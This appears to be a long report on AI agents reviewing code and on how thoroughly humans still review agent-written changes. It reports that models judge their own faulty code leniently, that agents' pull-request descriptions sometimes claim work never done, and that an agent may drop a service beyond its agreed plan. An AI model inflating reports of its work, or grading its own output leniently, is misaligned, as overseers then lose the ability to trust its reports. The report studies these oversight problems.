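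GitHub Copilot now has a Max tier in which eight agents review the same change and combine their findings, according to *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026). In the CRBugBench experiments, merging five separate reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised recall by 4.7 points and cost more than five times as much as one review. Asking a single agent for a more comprehensive list raised recall by 5.3 points at little or no extra cost. The same request barely helped Claude Opus 5, which already reported more than the other models. GitHub's agents may work differently, but buyers should not expect eight of them to find eight times as many faults as one.

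GitHub also runs a public leaderboard, ReviewBench, that scores recall and precision. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes short notes, checked it in October and reported that the leading entry found 26% of the confirmed problems with 87.8% precision. These figures are second-hand and come from an unusual source, but if they are right, a product that engineers like using may still miss about three quarters of the confirmed problems.

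Roman Gushchin built Sashiko, which uses a language model to review proposed changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. According to *The Sashiko patch-review system*, Gushchin tested it on 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had missed, and it found 53% of them. This is good evidence that Sashiko adds something to human review. It doesn't show that Sashiko is the better reviewer, because the test left out the bugs that people had caught, some of which Sashiko might miss.

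*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. Andrew Morton, a senior kernel developer, wanted to make Sashiko compulsory for changes to memory management, and pointed out that about 60% of its reviews found actual bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes replied that this was the rate per review, and that the rate per comment was worse. For example, if ten reviews contain three comments each, and six of the reviews each include one comment that identifies a real bug, then 60% of the reviews find a real bug but only 20% of the comments do. Overworked maintainers have to read the comments, and the Sashiko project warns that these may vary even when the input is the same.

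### What happens to agents' suggestions

Outside benchmarks, researchers usually have no list of real faults, so they track what developers do with an agent's advice. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects on GitHub, dating from 2022 to November 2025. Each conversation began with a comment on a block of changed code. The researchers identified 16 AI review bots and compared their comments with those from people. The bots started 56% of the conversations.

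Some comments included replacement code that the author could accept. Projects adopted 56.5% of these suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from agents. The study counted a suggestion as adopted if a later change to the same line was closer to the suggestion than to the original and survived into the merged code. But agents made more than three times as many suggestions, so the projects adopted about 14,500 from each group.

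The contrast between agents and people is sharper for defects. Projects adopted about 5,500 of the 33,019 suggestions that agents made about defects, and about 330 of the 616 that people made. A low adoption rate can therefore still produce a large number of useful repairs. People didn't necessarily find fewer defects, since they often describe a defect in words and leave the repair to the author.

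Zhong and colleagues also examined 383 rejected agent suggestions that had received a reply. The most common reason for rejection, at 28.7%, was that the suggestion was incorrect or would have broken the code. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem in a different way. The agent had probably found something worth fixing, but the researchers counted these suggestions as failures. The adoption rate therefore understates how often agents identify a real problem, though it can also overstate this when a developer accepts a harmless change just to end the conversation.

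When projects adopted agents' suggestions, the code grew by an average of 0.24 lines per suggestion, compared with 0.09 for people's suggestions. Agents' suggestions also slightly increased cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program, while people's suggestions slightly reduced it. Only nine of the 111 measures the researchers compared differed significantly.

These effects are small for any one suggestion, but they could add up over thousands of changes. Part of the difference may arise because agents comment on defects more often. About 38% of their suggestions concerned defects, compared with 2% of people's, and fixing a defect often means adding a check, which creates another line and another path through the code. The agents in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the adoption rates may be out of date.

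Anthropic's figures for its Code Review product look far better. Engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. Anthropic reports that the product found problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 problems each, and in 31% of changes of under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. In one case it warned that a single changed line would break a service's login system. The engineer fixed the line before merging and said they would not have caught the problem themselves.

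The 1% figure includes only findings that engineers said were wrong. An engineer may ignore a wrong finding without reporting it, and Anthropic does not report how often that happened. OpenAI's engineers changed their code after 52.7% of their AI reviewer's comments, which suggests that a large share of comments can lead to no change without anyone calling them wrong.

The share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this doesn't measure recall either, because it depends on how many of the changes contained something to find. The agents may be weaker on large changes, which produced at most 7.5 findings per 1,000 lines, compared with at least ten for small changes. Large changes may contain more routine code, but the agents also missed more in large changes in CRBugBench.

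Some teams define precision and recall by which suggestions are adopted, which makes their figures hard to compare with benchmark scores. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) defines precision as the share of the review bot's suggestions that the code's author incorporated, and recall as the share of all incorporated suggestions that came from the bot. If the bot makes no suggestions on a change, its precision for that change counts as perfect. A fault that nobody mentioned therefore affects neither number, however serious it is.

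Agreement with human reviewers is a similarly flawed measure. Many older benchmarks treat reviewers' comments as the correct answers, so an agent loses marks for reporting a real bug that the reviewers missed and gains marks for repeating a quibble. Only about 15% of the comments at Microsoft concerned defects, so an agent that matched such comments perfectly would mostly comment on other things.

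The number of faults that reach users is closer to what a company cares about, but it depends on the code's author, the tests and the release process as well as the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer merged changes at OpenAI later needed a bug fix. This is encouraging but could have several causes, as could the fall in the Claude Code team's revert rate. A company can measure the agent more directly by tracing customers' bug reports back to the changes that caused them and running the agent on each change. That would test the agent on the company's own code and on faults that its reviewers and tests had missed.

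## Whether agents miss the same faults that agents introduce

An agent that misses a quarter of the faults in a change may still be good enough if the next agent catches most of the faults it missed. Companies rely on this when they have several agents review the same change, but it works only if the agents miss different faults. It also matters which model wrote the code. If that model introduced a fault because it misunderstood the task, a reviewer with the same misunderstanding will probably approve the fault.

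### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a batch of changes contains 100 serious faults and each reviewer misses 20% of the faults they could catch. If the misses are independent, a fault that one reviewer missed is no harder than any other for the next. The first reviewer then leaves 20 faults, the second leaves 4, and the third leaves about 1.

Now suppose the reviewers are copies of one model, and no copy can find 15 of the faults. Each copy still misses 20 faults, those 15 plus 5 of the other 85. A second copy will probably find all 5 that the first one missed, but none of the 15. Two copies therefore leave about 15 faults, and so would ten. One copy plus an independent reviewer who misses 20% of everything leaves 4.

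Every reviewer in this example has a recall of 80%, so a company can't learn which case it is in from a benchmark that tests reviewers one at a time. The totals assume that one report is enough to stop a fault. If at least two of three independent reviewers had to report a fault to stop it, about 10 faults would get through instead of 1.

Reviewers can miss the same faults because they learned the same habits or because some faults are hard for anyone to see. The rate of shared misses is calculated the same way in both cases, but switching to a different model helps only if the cause is shared habits.

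### How often different models fail together

The security flaws in SecPRBench allow a rough check, on real code, of whether different models miss the same faults. The benchmark's four best models came from four different companies, and each missed about a quarter of the 265 flaws. If their misses had been independent, about one flaw would have got past all four. Instead, 23 flaws got past all eight models tested, including those four.

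Most research on shared errors uses exam questions, because it is easy to see when two models choose the same wrong answer. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so researchers have to subtract the agreement they would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would match on 82%. If two models with that accuracy match on 91% instead, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers,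 and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions. The researchers caution that they showed only a correlation, and that multiple-choice questions differ from the open-ended work people use these models for.

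*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a separate analysis. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

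The pattern has persisted in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. On one set of 400 pairs the models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean independence and 1 would mean that they always erred together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

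effective judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Three such opinions provide about as much statistical evidence as one and a half independent ones. The frontier models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models, but the small models were also much less accurate. A mixed panel of 11 judges chose correctly 91.5% of the time by majority vote, slightly less often than the three frontier models on their own (93.3%), so a second reviewer has to be accurate as well as different.

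### The same mistake in three programming languages

Choosing between answers differs from reviewing code, but two 2026 studies measured shared faults in programs that models wrote. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. Taking the majority output of five solutions to a problem raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five solutions came from one model, that share fell to 24%. Changing the model made much more difference than changing the programming language or the wording of the request. Many of the models were small or old, so the exact percentages may not hold for today's best agents.

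The other study, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program. This time coding agents wrote the programs, using 23 models and three languages. The researchers then ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that had passed an entry test.

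Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the agents made the same geometry mistake. The program had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is far larger when the points lie almost in a line. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

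The researchers then formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. Average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that such voting is useful, although more than half of the single programs' failures came from one very bad program, which the other two members of a group could easily outvote. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 failed on about 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419. Voting seems to have removed nearly all the individual mistakes but not the shared one.

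This experiment partly supports Monperrus's proposal to require agreement among several agents. Doing so would catch many accidental slips, but it would be much less reliable when the task is easy to misunderstand in a particular way. Using different models would only partly fix this.

### How models judge their own code

A model may also be too lenient towards its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models write solutions to programming problems and then judge whether each solution would pass each test. When a solution failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark it as passing if the solution was its own rather than an unrelated model's. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a few models showed no such bias.

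The 20-fold ratio sounds worse than it is, because GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly and so made few errors of any kind. The ratio also doesn't prove that GPT-5 favours its own code. If it wrote a faulty program because it misread the problem, it would probably misread the problem again when judging. A company that relies on the review would miss the fault in either case.

When models choose between two working programs, their apparent preference for their own code may be a preference for its style. *Style, Not Self* (2026) reports that in one comparison Claude favoured its own code by 11.8 percentage points more than a neutral judge did, without being told who wrote it. Much of this came from a preference for code with written explanations, which Claude tends to include. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave all the code the same style. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*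 (2026) similarly warns that early measurements did not separate bias from real differences in quality.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can find the mistakes it has just made. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard contest problems, then reviewed their own solutions and each other's. The reviewer could read a solution but not run it, and had to return a final program.

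| Author | Faulty solutions | Fixed by Claude | Fixed by GPT-5.5 | Working solutions broken by Claude | Working solutions broken by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 26 | 21 | 5 | 6 |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failures, so it could detect most of its own mistakes. Claude repaired five more. Some of these repairs may have come more from trying again than from noticing the fault, and at least one only removed formatting that the grading program couldn't read. Claude left too few faulty solutions of its own to compare the two reviewers on them.

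The table also shows that review by a different model can do harm. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's working programs, enough that Claude's solutions were better without review. Xiang and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.5 tended to discard a working design and start again when it was unsure. A reviewer that only reported problems would do less damage, provided something else checked its reports.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found a similar problem with self-review. A model that reviewed its own answers flagged a larger share of the errors than any other reviewer, but it rejected 35% of the correct answers. It made 6.6 rejections for every useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family. Only review by the model from the other family significantly improved accuracy.

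### One developer's logs

The most concrete evidence from everyday work comes from paddo, who objects to the Claude Code team's reliance on Claude alone to find bugs and vote on them. In paddo's projects, Claude reviews a change first, then OpenAI's Codex, xAI's Grok or Google's Gemini reviews it. Claude then checks each of the second model's findings against the code.

Between 20 September and 27 October 2026, paddo's logs recorded 51 such reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out, and Codex and Grok found it separately. Another let one user read other users' files. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

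paddo calls the numbers a signal and not a benchmark, for good reasons. Programmers or agents had sometimes changed the code between the two reviews, so Claude never had a chance to find some of the bugs. A single large pull request produced 12 of the 29 serious results, and all 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes. Claude did its reviews at medium effort, so a higher setting might have caught more. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo checked only a sample.

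The logs also lack a comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have caught some of the 44 bugs, since any reviewer who looks again may find something new. Some of paddo's other tests suggest that it would not have caught them all. Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts at one task, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in all four attempts at another task, and every model failed a third.

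Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared pairs of AI reviews on 150 errors planted in short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two separate Claude reviews together found 64 errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85. Two reviewers with the same individual scores as Claude and GPT-5.4 would have found about 96 if their misses had been independent.

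This only weakly supports paddo's advice to add a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer of this material. Only a third of the items were code, and Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on those. Results also varied widely between runs. Claude's three sets of reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the comparison used the best set. A program matched the findings to the planted errors, and Song did not check its results by hand.

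### Fresh sessions, tests and human reviewers

Teams that use the same model to write and review code often reply that the reviewer starts a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the code. There is good evidence that this conversation matters. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten frontier models and found that they often rated the same code or pull request more favourably when the conversation presented it as their own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own answers, even though they correct the same errors when a user presents them. Inserting a word such as "But" after the error made the models more likely to correct it, so they had the necessary knowledge but weren't using it.

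There is less evidence that a fresh session finds many more faults. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), reported an advantage for fresh sessions, but when Song removed one unreliable run and reanalysed the data, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Fresh reviews scored 28.6% and reviews in the original conversation scored 27.1% on a scale that combines precision and recall. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, a separate review by the same model helped GPT-5.5 a great deal but did not help Claude. A fresh session takes little effort and removes one source of leniency, but the reviewer has the same training and can still misread the task in the same way.

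Another reply is that tests and type checkers, which detect when a program uses the wrong kind of data, don't share a model's habits. In *How to Kill the Code Review*, Ankit argues that a second agent has "the same blind spots" and that teams should rely on checks that either pass or fail. Ankit, who runs a company that sells tools to engineering teams, gives no measurements of how often such checks catch what agents miss. The principle is still sound, since a type checker will reject a number where the program needs a date, however convincing the code looks.

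In the missile-defence experiment, a million tests against a separately written reference program exposed the mistake that so many agents had shared. But all of those agents' programs had already passed an entry test of 200 random cases. A fault that affects about 419 inputs in a million has only an 8% chance of appearing in 200 random tests. Tests can therefore miss faults too, and they lose their independence if the same agent writes them. An agent that confused the two circles in its code would probably use the wrong one in its tests as well. Ankit makes the same point, and wants people to set the criteria before an agent writes any code.

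Defenders of agent review also point out that people share habits. The 1986 experiment supports this: the human programmers' mistakes coincided far more often than they would by chance, and later work traced many of them to the same difficult geometry. People may still differ from each other more than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. However, those models are old, and forecasting is very different from code review.

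Comparing agents with people is more useful for deciding whether agents can replace human reviewers. In CRBugBench, human reviewers had missed half of the bugs and Claude Opus 5 missed 28%. If these misses were independent, both would have missed the same 14 bugs in every 100, but they both missed about 18. The correlation between their misses was about 0.17, much lower than the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured between frontier models on a different task.

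A human reviewer may therefore add more to an agent's review than the human's recall alone suggests. If an agent lets 20 faults through, a person who finds half of them would remove 10, while a second copy of the agent that missed 15 of the same faults would remove 5. But the bugs in CRBugBench come from the histories of software projects, so people probably made many of them. The estimate might be different for faults that agents introduced, or if an author or reviewer were deliberately hiding faults.

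## What human reviewers of agent code actually do

A human reviewer can catch faults that several agents all miss, but only by reading the change closely. Benchmarks can't show how often reviewers do that in companies where agents write most of the code. Surveys, interviews and the public records of open-source projects give a better idea, and they suggest people now approve a lot of code they have only partly read.

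### More code than people can read

If each change took ten minutes to review, Anthropic would have needed 52 full-time reviewers for its main codebase in May and 625 in September. The growth was probably less steep than that, because Anthropic (2026) seems to compare an average for May with a peak in September. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. At 17,000 changes a day, Anthropic would still have needed about 354 reviewers.

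Ten minutes is also a short review. At the pace Fagan planned for, it would cover 25 lines.

Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Monperrus says engineers at large organisations usually spend 10 to 15% of their hours on review. If Anthropic's engineers once did the same, reviewing eight times as much code at the old speed would take 80 to 120% of their working week. Clinton describes Claude as the "primary creator and reviewer" of the company's code.

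Anthropic is an extreme case, but Meta faces a milder version of the problem. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* reports that in one year the average change that people merged roughly doubled in length, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together these figures imply about three times as much code per developer. The paper attributes more than 80% of the rise in the number of changes to agents. The share of changes that reviewers reached within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. The growing queue at least suggests that reviewers were not approving every change as soon as they saw it.

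*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer who went from producing a few hundred lines of code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. At Fagan's pace, a team would need 67 to 133 hours of meetings to inspect one week of that developer's work.

Nobody can read all this code closely, so companies have to merge less of it, choose what to read, or skim.

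### Who reviews agents' pull requests on GitHub

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) looks for traces of human review in AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by agents and people. It examines 33,596 agent-written pull requests from open-source projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. For comparison, it also uses the projects with pull requests by both agents and people in the dataset.

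| Review on record | Agents' pull requests, all projects | Agents' pull requests, projects with both | People's pull requests, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By people only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| By people and agents | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |

People commented on only 16% of the agents' pull requests. But in projects with both agent and human authors, they commented on 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. Maintainers of those projects seldom took part in reviews, and did so about as often for agents' work as for human work.

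The low overall figure comes from the remaining projects, where people commented on about 10% of the agents' pull requests. The dataset has no human-written pull requests from those projects, so it can't show whether their maintainers treat agents' work differently from human work.

What people wrote depended on whether a pull request came from an agent or a person. In projects with both kinds, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests gave an agent an instruction, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. Excluding these instructions and messages to automated tools, people wrote about 43 comments for every 100 pull requests by agents and 74 for every 100 by people. Many of the remaining comments contain little information, such as "thanks" or "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

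But a reviewer who gives an agent an instruction may still have read the code. The researchers' program looked for an agent's name together with a verb such as "fix" or "update". If a reviewer found a subtle fault and asked Copilot to fix it, the program would probably count that as steering, although the same remark to a human author would count as review.

Duma and colleagues also count a change as unreviewed if a maintainer reads it carefully and merges it without comment, because their study can't detect such reading. They didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes either. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate study in which about 80% of AI-co-written pull requests from people who didn't own the code were merged without explicit review. That figure may also include changes that were read but not commented on.

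### How developers decide that code is good enough

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used agents regularly, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers work. Most reviewed the agents' output in some way, but many had found substitutes for reading all of it.

One substitute was the agent's plan, which several developers worked out in detail with the agent and then treated as a faithful account of what the agent did. This saves time if the agent follows the plan. In the sign-in example, though, the plan might say only "add a GitHub button", but the agent might later drop the old service when it found that the page was full.

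Others relied on passing tests, or skimmed function names and the agent's own summary. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code, which is close to StrongDM's approach. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because even agents from different companies make some of the same mistakes.

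Developers also trusted agents more in areas they knew less about. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". The review was thorough by most measures, but the developer admitted they were not a good judge of Go code.

At the other extreme, one developer read and approved every line because decisions colleagues made in meetings relied on someone knowing exactly how the code worked. That reason for reading the code would remain even if an agent found every fault.

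Even developers who were willing to read the code found it hard. They understood code less well when they hadn't written it, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Corrections added to the work, because an agent fixing one problem might alter several other places, and the developer then had to read the whole change again. A reviewer who asks for three corrections to a 500-line change, and rereads it after each one, may end up reading 2,000 lines.

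The developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. They listed actions the agent must never take, agreed on a design, and split large tasks into pieces they could test separately. None of this would appear in a count of review comments. This preparation also helps explain why they rarely watched an agent while it worked, since less can go wrong in a small, well-defined task.

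The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the researchers didn't observe anyone at work. The developers also gave agents fairly small tasks. Today's agents take on much longer ones, which probably makes shortcuts more tempting and close reading rarer.

### What the surveys add

More recent surveys suggest that these habits are common. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agent-written code, and only 2% said that reviewing it was generally not challenging. When the researchers asked 203 developers how they review such code, 63% said they compare it with the requirements, 56% said they inspect the diff, and half said they require extra human review for high-risk changes.

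Only 20% said they log or audit the agent's actions. A diff shows how the files changed, but not whether the agent deleted a test database or sent a customer's data to an outside service, so a person can approve every line and still miss the most harmful thing the agent did.

In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reports on, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but the effort that goes into manual review varies widely. In the same survey, 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

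The 82% is also compatible with the 47% whose organisations have agents review their own code, since many teams use both kinds of review. Among respondents, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool reports. This filters out false alarms but can't find faults the tool missed.

CodeRabbit, the survey's sponsor, sells AI code review and benefits if buyers think human reviewers are overwhelmed. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, says most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. Only 18% of respondents said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the architecture and how much damage it could do. That result may still be right, since Bacchelli and Bird found a similar lack of understanding at Microsoft in 2013, long before coding agents existed.

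Reviewers say they hold agents to a higher standard. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI. Of the respondents, 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written pull requests. If some doubt remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. For AI-written changes, they were also less willing to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence and more often wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves.

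These answers describe what reviewers intend to do, and they may not do it when 40 pull requests are waiting. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code revisions, some of them wrong. Telling developers that AI had written a revision had no clear effect on their decisions, but more complex code made them more likely to accept a wrong revision. This is worrying because 67% of LeadDev's respondents said pull requests had grown since their teams adopted AI.

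In Zhong and colleagues' study of review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. This is some evidence that they reviewed it more strictly, but the extra rounds could also mean that the code needed more correction.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper apparently based on the same survey, describes how reviewers decide which AI-written pull requests deserve their time. They look for a limited scope, evidence beyond the automated checks, and a person who answers questions and will maintain the code after it merges. Without these, many would postpone or reject the change. Reviewers therefore sometimes skip a review deliberately to protect their time. This is harmless unless someone merges the change anyway, in which case it does a great deal of harm.

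### Experiments on understanding and skill

Bainbridge warned that people lose skills they no longer practise. If that is happening to programmers, human review could keep getting weaker even if companies gave reviewers more time. The experiments so far mostly test the narrower question of how well people understand code that an AI has just helped them write.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, reports a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library they had never used, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill an engineer most needs when an agent's code fails. The assisted group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference too small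 to distinguish from chance.

Participants who asked the assistant to explain the code tended to score better than those who only had it write the code. But the participants chose how to use it, so the more curious programmers may have learned more anyway.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a similar experiment with coding agents by Balepur and colleagues. People who used an agent did better on an initial task but understood the code less well. When they later had to extend the program without the agent, their advantage largely disappeared. This only partly supports the worry about emergencies, because they don't seem to have fallen clearly behind the people who had worked by hand.

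Using AI may also make people overconfident. Rahman and colleagues cite an older experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 participants worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. Current models write much safer code, so the finding about security may no longer hold. Overconfidence is still a concern for human review, because people tend to look less closely at code they feel sure about.

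All three experiments studied people writing code with help, and none followed experienced engineers through months of doing little except review. Shen and Tamkin measured whether programmers learned something new, not whether a senior engineer forgets how to debug after delegating it for a year. Their results are most worrying for junior engineers, who would normally develop a reviewer's judgment by writing and fixing code themselves.

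### Weak review and unnecessary review

Monperrus argues that human approval of agent-written code often means little, and the surveys and interviews mostly support this. He also concludes that companies should stop requiring approval for routine changes, but weak reviews alone don't justify that. A review may find no problems because the change is sound or because the reviewer didn't look.

Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a week, and 20 of them contain serious faults that its agents missed. Its engineers have 100 hours for review. If they spend six minutes on every change and notice one fault in ten, they find two. A manager might reasonably conclude that finding two faults doesn't justify 100 hours of review.

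The company could instead spend an hour on each of the 100 riskiest changes. Meta's paper gives the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause serious incidents. A score that good would flag 12 of the 20 faulty changes. If engineers notice half of those faults in an hour's reading, they find six, three times as many in the same time. The other eight faulty changes merge with no human review, so the company still needs good tests and a quick way to undo mistakes.

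The detection rates are invented, but the example shows that weak review can be a reason to review fewer changes more carefully. That requires a reliable way to choose which changes to review. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny.

To show that human review is unnecessary, a company would need evidence that results don't get worse without it. Meta comes closest to providing this. It reports in a footnote that experts examined the incidents caused by changes that RADAR had reviewed, and that "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". The wording is unclear, but it may mean that human review would have prevented none of these incidents. Even so, the experts already knew how each incident had turned out, and RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so this is little evidence about harder changes.

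Human reviewers caught roughly 100 bugs in CRBugBench that the best agent missed, which is direct evidence that they can still add something. Those reviewers worked on ordinary open-source changes and probably had more time for each one than an engineer facing a queue of agents' pull requests. These were reasonable conditions for review, and perhaps few companies still offer them.

Wang and colleagues say that review on the Claude Code team is meant to build a shared understanding of the code as well as to find defects. Meta's researchers studied whether automated review reduces this understanding and concluded that the trade-off is favourable so far, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people typically review. They warn that the trade-off may not stay favourable as RADAR covers more of the code.

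Most companies couldn't tell whether dropping human review had done any harm. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, and 24% said theirs track no review metrics. The Claude Code team does better by measuring how many human approvals each change needs and how long the change waits for a person. The team treats any rise in reverts or incidents as a sign that it has only moved the work from reviewing code to repairing it.

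Estes and colleagues propose an experiment that would help distinguish weak review from unnecessary review. Reviewers usually see only a diff and the agent's own description, which sometimes lists work the agent never did. The researchers would show some reviewers the diff alone, others the full log of the agent's actions, and others a short summary of that log. The summary would separate what the agent claimed from what its tools recorded, and show whether a passing test belonged to the project or was a script the agent wrote for itself. The researchers would mainly measure how often reviewers approve incorrect changes. If the summary sharply reduced that rate, much of the weakness in human review would come from what reviewers are shown, which companies could fix without hiring more reviewers.

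## Whether agents can keep a large system well designed over time

Better summaries might help a reviewer catch a faulty change, but a system's architecture can get worse even when every change is correct. A reviewer who looks at one change at a time may never see the problem, and it may not harm the company until months later.

### Twenty correct changes

Suppose the company with the sign-in page sells subscriptions, and customers whose payment fails keep their access for 14 days. An agent builds this rule into the sign-in page. Over the next four months, agents make 19 more changes that need the same rule, for features such as downloads, invoices and the mobile app, and they write a new version of it each time. One version compares dates, another counts 336 hours, and a third queries the billing system. Every version is correct and passes its own test.

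The company then extends the period to 30 days, and somebody has to find all twenty copies. With a 95% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A search for "14 days" would miss the copy that counts hours, and that copy's test would still pass because it checks for the old period. A customer whose payment failed 20 days ago could sign in but not download an invoice. If the agents had put the rule in one place and used it everywhere, the change would have taken one edit.

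It is hard to say which of the twenty changes a reviewer should have rejected. The twelfth change adds a few correct lines, and a reviewer would object only if they knew about the other eleven copies and expected the rule to change. Benchmarks that measure how well agents find faults would not help, because nothing is broken yet. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) argues that a series of locally good changes never produces good system-wide qualities by accident.

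Agents also make design decisions that nobody recognises as such. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) cites Konrad and colleagues, who call this "vibe architecting" and found that changing only the wording of a prompt can change the structure of the system produced for the same task. An engineer who asks for "a quick fix to downloads" may unknowingly lead the agent to write the second copy of the rule.

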